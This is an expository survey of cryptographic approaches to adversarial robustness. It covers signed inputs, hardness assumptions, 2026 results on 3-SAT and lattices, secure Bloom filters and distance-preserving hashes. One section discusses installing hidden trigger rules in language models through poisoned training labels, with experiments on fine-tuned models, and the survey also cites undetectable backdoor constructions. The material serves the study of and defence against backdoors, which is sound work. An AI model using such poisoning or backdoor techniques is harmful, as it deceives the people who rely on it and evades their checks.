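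If the attacker has won, the classifier did not abstain, so σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under the decoded key, which is still vk. If x′ differs from x, the forger has a valid signature on a message that the challenger never signed. If x′ equals x, the original classifier must already have been wrong about x, which happens with probability equal to its clean error α. Therefore

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ α + Pr[forgery].

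If signatures are unforgeable, the last term is negligible. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs only to change the input enough to fool the original classifier and overwrite the signature. Garg and colleagues keep the signature short by assuming an especially strong one-way function.

The proof uses nothing about the original classifier except its clean error, and it does not need the change to x to be small. Suppose the encoded key has 100,000 bits and the code corrects 10,000 errors. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits, so the attacker may replace the entire picture and still fail. The budget limits changes to the encoded key so that the key can be recovered and used with the signature to detect changes to the picture.

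The wrapper can also be applied to a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly, which other researchers had constructed from cryptographic assumptions. On the wrapped task, an attacker with unlimited computation is almost certain to defeat any efficiently learned classifier, but there is a classifier whose error efficient attackers cannot raise above its clean error. The advantage of limiting the attacker's computation therefore does not come from starting with an unnecessarily weak classifier.

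For systems that cannot abstain, Garg and colleagues make the signature itself determine the label. An input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and n copies of a string. The correct label is 1 if the string is a valid signature on the message and 0 otherwise, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which exceeds the budget, and a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited computation can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over a single copy, and so wins whenever the label is 0, which is half the time.

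### Standard assumption or natural data

Garg and colleagues rely on a standard assumption but had to change the data to use it. Their guarantee covers adaptive queries and attackers who read the code. Shi and colleagues do not change the data, but they need a new assumption about neural networks, and their guarantee no longer holds if someone steals the ensemble. In a thesis, Shi also obfuscates a simple kind of pattern matching that resembles an ensemble's vote, but that would not hide the networks.

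Shi calls the choice of assumption a balancing act. An assumption that is too strong makes the proof trivial and can't be checked, while one that is too weak may not allow a reduction. The random-label assumption is easier to check, since testing one network without queries is much simpler than testing every strategy against an ensemble. But cryptographers trust an assumption mainly because many people have tried for years to refute it and failed. The published evidence for the random-label assumption is a small set of experiments by its proposers, with mixed results.

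## Which hardness assumption to rely on

Most proofs so far assume that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem. A designer can choose among many such problems, and some are much safer to rely on than others.

### Why NP-hardness is not enough

The best-known hard problems are the NP-hard ones, which have an efficient algorithm only if P = NP. One such problem is deciding whether a network of ReLU units has an input within given limits that produces a given kind of output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. The search for an adversarial example has this form, yet attackers usually find one for an ordinary network in seconds.

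This is possible because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for the problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. The networks in such a proof are built to encode logic puzzles, while an attacker faces networks that come from ordinary training. The search could be NP-hard and still be easy for all but one picture in a million, in which case an attacker would almost always succeed.

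A security proof needs average-case hardness, which means that efficient algorithms fail on almost all instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies average-case hardness for any problem in NP.

Cryptographers have linked worst-case hardness to average-case hardness for some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for random instances of a problem called learning with errors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems on every lattice. A random instance is therefore about as hard as those problems on the hardest lattice. But those problems ask only for rough approximations and are probably not NP-hard, so the link probably doesn't make random instances as hard as the worst case of an NP-hard problem.

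### Ranking the assumptions

Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai proposed criteria for hardness assumptions in a 2016 position paper. Their main criterion is that an assumption should be independent of the scheme it supports, since otherwise a proof may do little more than assume its conclusion. The assumption should also take one of two simple forms. In the first, no efficient algorithm can solve random problems that can be generated efficiently and whose solutions can be checked efficiently. In the second, no efficient algorithm can tell two given distributions apart.

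A designer's safest assumption is that one-way functions exist. Any secure signature scheme or pseudorandom generator yields a one-way function, so this assumption is true if even one of many unrelated candidates is secure.

Assumptions about specific problems are riskier, because a problem can turn out to be easy even if one-way functions exist. In learning parity with noise, the task is to find a secret string s of n bits from answers to questions, some of which are answered wrongly. Each question is a random n-bit string a, and the correct answer is 1 if a and s are both 1 in an odd number of positions. Without errors, a little more than n answers are enough to calculate s by elimination. If each answer is wrong with probability 10% and n = 500, the chance that 500 answers are all correct is about 10^−23, and elimination with even one wrong answer usually gives a useless result. Learning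 with errors, or LWE, is similar but uses whole numbers modulo q and adds a small error to every answer. Designers accept the extra risk because they can also use these problems to build public-key encryption, which nobody knows how to build from one-way functions alone.

Sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, is the problem of deciding whether random data points vary slightly more in some direction that involves only a few coordinates. Statisticians have studied it extensively, but it has much less of a track record in cryptography than LWE.

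More powerful tools usually need stronger assumptions. Fully homomorphic encryption can be built from LWE if the number of computation steps is limited in advance. The known way to remove the limit also assumes that it is safe to encrypt a key under itself. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based their 2020 construction of indistinguishability obfuscation on four assumptions, so its security proof fails if any of them is false. A large quantum computer would break one of the four, which concerns elliptic curves. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that the usual kind of reduction cannot base the security of short proofs for arbitrary NP statements on any falsifiable assumption.

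An assumption invented for one defense ranks last. The random-label assumption of Shi and colleagues, for example, is very close to what they wanted to prove, and nobody outside this line of work has a reason to test it.

### Hardness that works against the defender

The signature construction uses a hard problem to stop the attacker, while *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses one to stop the learner. The paper describes a task for which a robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner can find one.

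The construction starts with a pseudorandom generator that has a trapdoor. The generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, the product of two secret primes, and outputs one bit of each root. Only someone who knows the primes can distinguish its output from random strings. One class of inputs consists of random strings, and the other consists of the generator's outputs. Each input also includes its label as an extra bit.

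An ordinary learner reads the extra bit and makes no mistakes. The attacker changes that bit, so a robust classifier has to tell the generator's strings from random ones. Efficient learners can barely do better than chance at this if recognizing perfect squares modulo N is hard, an assumption Goldwasser and Micali used in 1982.

A robust classifier exists because the generator's strings are rare. Suppose inputs have 10,000 bits and the generator starts from 5,000 random bits. It can produce at most 2^5,000 of the 2^10,000 possible strings. The chance that a random string is within 1,000 bit flips of any of them is below 2^−300. A classifier with unlimited computing power could therefore tolerate 500 changed bits by finding the nearest string that the generator can produce.

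*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that the primes help to recognize only an intact string, although Bubeck and colleagues describe their robust classifier as efficient for anyone who knows the primes. If an attacker has changed some bits, the classifier has to try every way of changing them back. For three bits out of 10,000 there are about 170 billion ways, and for 20 bits about 4 × 10^61.

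Degwekar and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code and need only one-way functions. In a simplified version of their task, the defender's ideal classifier has a key k for a pseudorandom function F_k, which looks like a random function to anyone without the key. Each input contains a plain copy of its label y, followed by an error-correcting encoding of a random string x and the bit F_k(x) ⊕ y. With the key, a classifier can decode x, compute F_k(x) and recover y even if an attacker has changed an eighth of the input's bits. A learner without the key cannot recover the label once the attacker changes the plain copy, because that would require predicting F_k on a new string.

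Their second construction assumes that learning parity with noise or LWE is hard. It tolerates fewer changes, about √m for inputs of m bits, but an efficient learner can also work out from the training examples how to generate new labeled ones. It still cannot classify altered examples. In a third construction, the label is a function that is hard to compute on average, and no efficient robust classifier exists.

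The table shows whom the hardness restricts in each result.

| Result | Assumption | Whom the hardness restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: signed inputs | One-way functions, exponentially hard ones for very short signatures | The attacker |
| Shi and colleagues: ensemble with secret labels | Random-label assumption | The attacker, whatever their computing power |
| Bubeck and colleagues: robust classifier that is hard to learn | Recognizing squares modulo N is hard | The learner |
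| Degwekar and colleagues: robust classifier that is hard to learn | One-way functions, or else parity with noise or LWE | The learner |
| Degwekar and colleagues: robust classifier that is hard to run | Functions that are hard on average | Every efficient classifier |
| Döttling and colleagues: distance chosen after training | Public-key encryption | Small classifiers |
| Gluch and colleagues: transferable attack | Public-key encryption | The defender |
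| Gluch and colleagues: active defense | Computing on encrypted data, short proofs, and a long computation without shortcuts | Both sides |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: signature backdoor | One-way functions | Testers who send queries |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: backdoor in random Fourier features | Lattice problems related to LWE | Testers who read the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: backdoor in random ReLU units | Sparse PCA | Testers who read the weights |

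Only the signature construction and the active defense use a standard kind of assumption to protect a defender. In most of the other results, the assumption limits what a defender or a buyer can do.

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, then one-way functions exist. If the task also has some further natural properties, it yields a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification produced these cryptographic tools, so they suggest that efficient robust learning may be possible for natural tasks and that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

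This argument for optimism is limited by its strict definition of "hard to learn", which requires a single efficient attacker to reduce every efficiently learned classifier to the accuracy of a coin toss. Robust networks for small color images already do much better than chance under attack, so the converse does not explain why they still do worse than people.

### What a gap between attackers implies

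Garg and colleagues proved a converse about the attacker's side. Suppose efficient attackers beat a learner with probability at most α, while unlimited attackers beat it with probability at least β. If β − α is at least one over some polynomial, then some problem in NP is hard on average. The theorem requires an efficient learner, an efficient program that generates labeled inputs, and an efficient way to check whether two inputs are within the budget.

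Take α = 10% and β = 90%. The proof turns the security game into a generator of logical formulas:

1. Train a classifier h and draw a test input (x, y). Write a formula whose solutions are the altered inputs that win the game. A standard translation does this, because a program can check a win.
2. This formula has a solution at least 90% of the time, but an efficient solver finds one at most 10% of the time, since each solution is a successful attack.
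3. Combine 100 independent formulas into one that asks for solutions to at least 50 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that fewer than 50 have solutions is at most e^−32, or about 10^−14.
4. Suppose that an efficient solver succeeds on the combined formula with probability p. To attack a new classifier, hide its formula at a random place among 99 others. The solver cannot tell which one matters, so it solves that one with probability at least p/2. This cannot exceed 10%, so p is at most 20%.
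5. Ask for solutions to many combined formulas at once. The solver's chance falls roughly as 0.2^m for m of them, so about 55 bring it near 2^−128, while all 55 almost certainly have solutions.

This is weaker than a one-way function. With a one-way function f, someone can pick x and publish f(x), creating a hard problem whose solution they already know, so they can use x as a key. Here, the challenger trains a classifier and samples a picture without knowing any adversarial example for it. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between attackers also yields one-way functions.

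### The assumption about the data

These theorems also depend on an assumption about the input distribution, which authors often leave unstated. In the proof for signed inputs, the forger has to run the attacker and provide everything the attacker may use, including new labeled examples, the classifier's answers and, in stronger versions of the game, true labels for any input. Garg and colleagues note that the forger can do this if small circuits can generate the examples, run the classifier and compute the true labels. Otherwise, one has to assume that the signature scheme stays secure against forgers who get this help from outside.

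Access to true labels could help an attacker forge signatures. Suppose an input's true label depended on whether a number in it was a perfect square modulo N, and the security of the signatures depended on this being hard to decide. An attacker could then solve the hard problem by asking for true labels. Nothing suggests that the labels of photographs of pigs and airliners would help forge signatures, so the assumption is mild for signed photographs.

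The converse has a stronger requirement: an efficient program that can generate unlimited new labeled inputs. A fixed collection of photographs is not enough, and an image generator's pictures may differ from photographs in ways that affect robustness. If someone proved a gap between attackers for camera photographs, the converse would not apply until they also showed that such a program could produce those photographs.

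A proof for unmodified photographs would be even harder. Cryptographers choose the distribution of their problems, for example by drawing the numbers in an LWE instance at random. Nobody knows how to turn those random numbers into a realistic photograph and a plausibly trained network, which a reduction from LWE to fooling an image classifier would have to do because the attacker may fail on anything else.

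### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Several assumptions changed in 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

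2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

The hypothesis was about the worst case, so it did not provide one-way functions even when researchers believed it. But its failure affects average-case assumptions, because an algorithm that works on every formula also works on random ones.

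To get very short signatures, Garg and colleagues rely on exponentially hard one-way functions, which take at least 2^(cn) steps to invert for some c > 0. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes a function f on n bits. One can invert f on an output z by solving a 3-SAT formula with a variable for each input bit and each gate. Its clauses require every gate to work correctly and the output to equal z. The formula has about n + s variables, and the number of clauses is proportional to n + s.

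Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, give the time for such a formula with N variables as 2^O(N/√(log N)). The result depends on the size of the circuit:

| Gates in the circuit | Exponent of the time to invert f, up to a constant | Can f still be exponentially hard? |
|---|---|---|
| n | n/√(log n) | No |
| n · √(log n) | n | Yes |
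| n · log n | n · √(log n) | Yes |

In the last row, the algorithm is slower than trying all 2^n inputs. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) runs into the same limit with certain graph problems, whose natural encodings need about n log n variables.

The refutation rules out exponential hardness for one candidate, a function that Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000 in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. But it gives nothing new for subset sum, another problem that cryptographers have used to build one-way functions. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for subset sum still take about 2^(n/2) steps.

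Strassle and Subercaseaux extend the result beyond small circuits. They prove that the same saving applies whenever a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can check a problem's solutions in linear time. Turning such a machine into a circuit generally takes about n log n gates, so the direct method in the table does not cover these problems. Exponentially hard one-way functions can still exist, but computing them must take more than linear time on such a machine.

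The practical effect is tiny, because √(log n) grows so slowly. It reaches 10 only when n = 2^100.

Garg and colleagues do not need exponential hardness for their purpose. They want signatures whose length is a polynomial in log n, while forging one takes more than polynomial time in n. Suppose that forging a signature with security parameter κ takes only 2^√κ steps. Setting κ = (log n)^4 makes this

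2^((log n)²) = n^(log n),

which exceeds every polynomial in n. The signature's length is a polynomial in κ and therefore still a polynomial in log n. The same argument works for hardness 2^(κ^c) with any constant c > 0, which is called subexponential hardness.

Ordinary one-way functions would suffice for a weaker version of the theorem. The designer could set κ to a small power of n, giving signatures of about √n bits. Efficient attackers would still fail, and an unlimited attacker could still win by changing slightly more than √n bits, well within the budget of a constant fraction of n. The shorter signatures in the full theorem only widen the gap between the two attackers.

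Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back on a weaker hypothesis from 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are far from refuting this claim. A 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^o(1)) steps would threaten subexponentially hard one-way functions, because its running time would remain subexponential even for circuits of any polynomial size. Fortnow writes that OpenAI's result does not get close to such an algorithm.

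### Structured and unstructured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers about lattices. One describes an attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption, as Alexander Martin reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

The attack targets structured lattices, which cryptographers use to make keys smaller and encryption faster. Plain LWE uses lists of unrelated numbers. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that Module-LWE replaces each number with a polynomial of degree below d, and uses lists of k of them. Plain LWE is the case d = 1, and Ring-LWE, the most structured version, is the case k = 1. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored this structure.

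Anthropic's attack exploits it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time on a quantum computer as d^(log d) for fixed k, up to a constant in the exponent. This is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If the constant were 1, a designer would need d of about 2,500 for 128 bits of security and about 65,500 for 256 bits. Doubling the bits would therefore make d about 26 times as large, whereas under the best earlier attacks d would only roughly double.

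Current encryption standards remain safe from this attack. They fix d at 256 and increase k to gain security, and the exponent in the attack's running time grows as a polynomial in k. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. It expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. In a footnote, CIRG mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, which other researchers derived from OpenAI's refutation.

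Anthropic found no better attack of either kind on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened their theoretical foundations. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. That evidence applies to the lattice-based results in the table of assumptions, because none of them needs the polynomial structure. Degwekar and colleagues use plain LWE. The backdoor in random Fourier features uses a continuous version of LWE, and *Beyond LWE* cites a proof that anyone who could solve the continuous version could also solve the plain one.

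### Weaknesses without details

OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. In *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026), a story that ABC News carried, the Associated Press reported that these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice attack. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

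According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the two companies named no affected algorithm and will not publish their methods. They did say that the flaws do not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. Someone whose proof relies on factoring or elliptic curves therefore cannot tell whether the assumption has become weaker. A long record of failed attacks is also weaker evidence for an assumption when successful attacks are kept secret.

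### Proofs that allow a replacement

An assumption may fail after a system is in use, so it matters whether the designer can replace it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Suppose a designer had used HAWK to sign inputs for a classifier. The proof by Garg and colleagues assumes only that signatures are hard to forge, so it applies unchanged to any other secure scheme. Switching schemes would require signing the inputs again and updating the verification program, but not retraining the classifier or finding a new proof.

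The designer could also prepare for a failure by attaching two signatures from unrelated schemes and having the classifier abstain unless both are valid. A successful attacker would then have to forge both, so

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ clean error + min(Pr[forgery 1], Pr[forgery 2]).

If someone broke the first scheme completely, the second would still protect the classifier. Using both requires a longer input and a second verification. For encryption, CIRG likewise recommends hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems in which operators can quickly replace any one scheme.

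Other constructions are harder to repair if their hardness assumption fails. The backdoor in random Fourier features depends on a problem whose instances look like Gaussian weights, so its designer could not simply switch to factoring. The proof for Shi and colleagues' ensemble has no substitute for the random-label assumption, so a new hard problem from cryptography will not restore the proof if that assumption fails.

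## Why some learned systems have such guarantees and practical classifiers do not

Databases, web caches and spam filters often use Bloom filters, which give yes-or-no answers that are sometimes wrong. Cryptographers can prove a Bloom filter secure against adaptive queries assuming only that one-way functions exist. Similar proofs exist for some filters that contain a trained model and some methods of comparing images, but not for practical image classifiers or language models.

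### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set. It accepts every member of the set, but it also accepts each non-member with some small probability ε, an error called a false positive. A standard filter uses several hash functions to map each member to a few positions in a string of bits, and sets those bits to 1. It then accepts any input whose positions all hold a 1. An email provider could store a million approved senders this way. For ε = 1%, the filter needs at least 6.6 million bits, or about 0.8 megabytes, which is much less than the addresses themselves would take.

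The 1% holds for addresses chosen without any knowledge of the filter. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, consider a spammer who writes to their own account from many addresses, sees which messages arrive, and uses the answers to predict other addresses that will get through. Their security game has three steps:

1. The attacker chooses a set S of n members.
2. The challenger builds a filter for S, using fresh random choices.
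3. The attacker makes up to t queries, choosing each in light of earlier answers, and then names an input x*.

The attacker wins if the filter accepts x*, x* is not in S, and the attacker has not queried x*. Without the last condition, the attacker could try about a hundred random addresses and name one that worked. The filter is secure if, for every polynomial t, no efficient attacker wins with probability above ε plus a negligible amount. Here ε has the same role as the permitted risk R(n) in the game of Garg and colleagues.

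Naor and Yogev make any Bloom filter secure by first applying a pseudorandom permutation to its inputs, a keyed, reversible scrambling that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The defender draws a secret key, stores the scrambled members, and scrambles each query before looking it up. If the scrambling were truly random, a new input x* would map to a random new value, and the filter would accept it with probability at most ε, whatever the attacker had learned. An attacker who did noticeably better against the real scheme could therefore tell the permutation from a random one.

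The guarantee requires λ extra bits of memory for the key, perhaps 128, and one encryption per query. Naor and Yogev's version, which uses the AES cipher built into most processors, is about as fast as an insecure filter. The guarantee holds even if the attacker reads all of the filter's memory except the key.

They also prove that any secure filter that saves memory requires one-way functions. If none existed, an attacker could query random inputs and efficiently compute a set and random choices that would have produced the same answers. A filter built from these would agree with the real one on nearly all inputs, so its false positives would very probably be false positives of the real filter too. Without a hardness assumption, a defender can still withstand t queries, but needs memory proportional to t.

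### Bloom filters with a trained model

A learned Bloom filter uses less memory than a standard one by adding a model trained to recognize members of the set. In the usual design, the system answers yes if the model gives an input a high score. Otherwise it checks a small backup filter, which catches the members that the model missed. A browser might use this to warn about malicious web addresses. But an attacker can make a harmless address look malicious to the model, for instance by removing the "s" from "https". The system then returns a false positive without checking the backup filter, so securing that filter doesn't prevent the attack.

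*Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) uses the model only to choose which of two filters checks each input, and that filter makes the final decision. Each filter has its own secret permutation. Even if the attacker knows the model and can train others like it, the chance of a false positive is at most that of the weaker filter, plus a negligible amount. The proof uses no property of the model, so it also holds if the attacker has poisoned the training data.

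The model therefore contributes nothing to security, though it may save memory. In tests without attackers on a public collection of web addresses, the learned filters nearly always had fewer false positives than plain secure filters of the same size. Almashaqbeh and colleagues calculate that for 1.7 million addresses and 2 megabytes, their filter does better than the plain one if at most half of the queries are hostile.

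That last result does not match the paper's formulas and sizes. A plain filter would have about 1.1% false positives. The learned version uses 1 megabyte for the model and half a megabyte for each of its two filters. Those two filters average at least 10% false positives, however the addresses are divided between them. An attacker who sent little more than a tenth of the traffic, split evenly between the two filters, would give the learned version more false positives than the plain filter.

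A stricter game also lets the attacker decline to guess. The attacker gains 1/ε for a false positive and loses 1/(1 − ε) for a wrong guess, so random guessing gains nothing on average. Suppose a filter has a small chance of being built so badly that it accepts everything. It may still satisfy the original definition, which averages over all filters the challenger might build, but an attacker who can recognize the bad ones will guess only against those. Almashaqbeh and colleagues have a second construction that is secure in this game.

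### Hashes that preserve distance

An image classifier depends on similarity between inputs, which is irrelevant to membership in a set. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) studies functions that compress inputs into short hashes from which anyone can still tell whether two inputs are close. In one example, two authorities want to compare photographs of suspects using only the hashes. Someone might alter their face slightly to avoid a match, or to match a different person.

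In their strongest game, the attacker receives the complete description of the hash function h and then outputs x and y. The attacker wins if comparing h(x) with h(y) gives the wrong answer, and the probability of winning must be negligible. The defender has no secret key, so the attacker has full white-box access.

One construction uses a collision-resistant hash function g, for which no efficient attacker can find two different inputs with the same output. The designer fixes many overlapping groups of positions in the input. The hash h(x) lists the value of g on the bits in each group, and two inputs count as close if most entries in their lists agree. If x and y differ in only a few positions, most groups contain the same bits in both inputs, so most entries agree. If x and y are far apart, many groups differ. To make them look close, an attacker would need g to give the same output for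 the different bits that x and y have in some group, which is a collision.

The guarantee does not cover pairs whose distance is near the threshold. Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021) remove this gap in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* by relying on the hardness of a standard problem about unstructured lattices. For a threshold of t differing bits, their hashes have about λ²t bits, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With λ = 128 and t = 100, this is 1.6 million bits, more than the 1.2 million in an uncompressed color picture of 224 by 224 pixels. They also prove that any such hash needs roughly t bits. Boyle and colleagues prove that no compression is possible for some other properties, such as which of two numbers is larger.

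In *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) apply the idea to pictures, measuring distance by adding up the changes in pixel values. An attacker cannot make their system classify two close pictures as different, but they do not prove that an attacker cannot find two different pictures that it classifies as close. They divide a 224-by-224 color picture into 1,000 blocks, and each block takes 0.013 seconds for changes of up to 1% and 0.26 seconds for changes of up to 14%. A comparison would take about 13 seconds or 4.4 minutes if the blocks ran one after another, though they can run in parallel. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses hashes of this kind to construct watermarks for generated text.

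| System | How the attacker wins | What the attacker may see | Assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter (Naor and Yogev) | The filter accepts a new non-member | Everything but the key | One-way functions | A key and one encryption per query |
| Learned Bloom filter (Almashaqbeh and colleagues) | The same | Everything but the two keys | One-way functions | A second filter |
| Approximate distance (Boyle and colleagues) | Two hashes give the wrong answer | Everything | Collision-resistant hashing | No guarantee near the threshold |
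| Exact distance (Fleischhacker and colleagues) | The same | Everything | A lattice problem | Long hashes |

### Why classifiers cannot copy these designs

In all of these systems, a short program defines the right answer, and every decision passes through a cryptographic function. The owner of a Bloom filter has the complete list of members and could avoid all errors by storing it, but accepts some to save memory. The secret key makes it unpredictable which queries will produce those errors. An image classifier makes errors because nobody has a program that computes the true label, so its designer cannot choose which images it gets wrong.

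Putting a pseudorandom permutation in front of an image classifier would not help, because it would turn nearly identical pictures into unrelated strings. A classifier can label new pictures only because they resemble its training pictures, and the permutation would destroy that resemblance. A list of email addresses does not have this problem, since approving one address implies nothing about another that differs by one letter. Milder scrambling, such as shuffling pixels, leaves enough structure for the network to learn from, but an attacker can exploit the same structure.

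A distance-preserving hash makes it possible to tell from the hashes of two pictures whether the pictures are close. A designer could store the hashes of labeled pictures, give each new picture the label of any stored picture close to it, and abstain when no stored picture is close. The security proof would cover the comparison, but the classifier would abstain on almost every new photograph, because two photographs of the same pig usually differ in most of their pixels. This design suits a service that looks for slightly altered copies of known pictures. A designer can similarly protect a narrow rule for a language model, such as a ban on sending one particular password, but has no program that recognizes a good answer.

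### Whether training can install a hidden rule

Garg and colleagues write their signature check as a program. A theorem about backdoors shows why training a network to learn such a check from labeled examples, though more convenient, is unlikely to produce a secret.

Kaneko considers an attacker who wants a model to misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers. A rule V determines which inputs are triggers. The attacker uses V to label a set of examples and trains the model on them. The training procedure is public, and the labels are the only way V can influence it. Suppose the finished model misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misbehaves on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. Anyone else with as many labeled examples can run the same training and check when the resulting model misbehaves. This gives them a copy of V that is wrong on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs.

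Installing a rule V through poisoned labels is the same as learning V from examples, so poisoned labels cannot install V if no efficient algorithm can learn it. If they can install V, a defender with equally good examples can reconstruct it. Both results hold even if V contains a secret key.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied these by 16 secret weights, added the results modulo 1,024, and called the input a trigger if the total was at least 512. In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only one position mattered. In the hard version, all the weights were random. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned the same base model on equally many examples. These are the accuracies with 10,000 triggers, where 50% is chance:

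| Secret weights | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's copy, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position matters | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All random | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With random weights, the models memorized many training examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so this shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such a rule, not that every efficient method would.

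In a second experiment, a trigger was any input that contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy. The numbers tested were 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000, and the two were never more than one step apart. But the defender usually has no labeled triggers. When Kaneko used an existing method to find likely triggers and labeled them by the model's behavior, the defender did about as well for one or two strings but mostly failed for ten. For three published backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's 80% to 88%.

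Suppose a defender trains a network to recognize altered pictures by a secret rule, and the network learns the rule only from labels. The theorem implies that an attacker who obtains enough labels can learn the rule too. An attacker with black-box access can obtain labels by querying the network.

The argument is weaker for robustness in general. The copy is right about most inputs from its training distribution, but an attacker needs to find the rare inputs where the classifier errs, and the copy can err on different ones. The theorem also covers only secrets that enter through labels, so it does not rule out a trained network whose errors are hard to find for some other reason. However, the success of transfer attacks suggests that networks often share their errors.

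### Random networks and a single gradient step

Several theorems show that errors are easy to find in networks with random weights, so a network's size and randomness do not by themselves make its errors hard to find. Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham proved in 2020 that gradient descent finds small adversarial changes for most inputs to random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower. Sébastien Bubeck and three coauthors proved in 2021 that a single step of gradient descent is enough for wide random networks with one hidden layer. Later that year, Peter Bartlett, Bubeck and Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri extended the analysis to random networks with several layers.

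A rough calculation shows why one step works. Consider a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵢ · ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

where each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, the entries of each wᵢ are random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and the input x has d entries and length √d. The label is the sign of f(x).

Each ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ then behaves like a standard Gaussian, and f(x) is typically about 0.7 in size. The gradient of f, which gives the direction of fastest change, also has length about 0.7. A step of length s along the gradient, taken in the direction that pushes f(x) toward the opposite sign, therefore changes the output by about 0.7s. A step of length 2 changes it by about 1.4, or two standard deviations, which is enough to flip the label for about 95% of inputs. An input with 150,528 entries has length √d ≈ 388, so this step changes it by only about 0.5%. Most of a proof consists of showing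 that the gradient hardly changes along the step, because such a small step switches very few units on or off in a wide network.

Finding an adversarial example for a random network is easy on average, even if the network has billions of weights, whereas cryptography relies on problems that are hard on average.

Training changes the weights, so these theorems do not apply to a finished classifier. Single gradient steps fool many ordinarily trained networks, while networks trained on adversarial examples resist them much better. The theorems therefore show only that hardness is absent before training, so if a trained network has it, the data or the training must have produced it.

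### Guarantees from assumptions about the data

A designer can also avoid cryptography entirely and make assumptions about the data. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, assume that inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution, in which all d entries are independent with variance 1. They compare their learner with the best classifier whose boundary stays away from most inputs. Specifically, for every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs may be within r of a point with a different label. Their algorithm produces a classifier that an attacker with budget r can defeat with probability at most

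opt + O(Kr),

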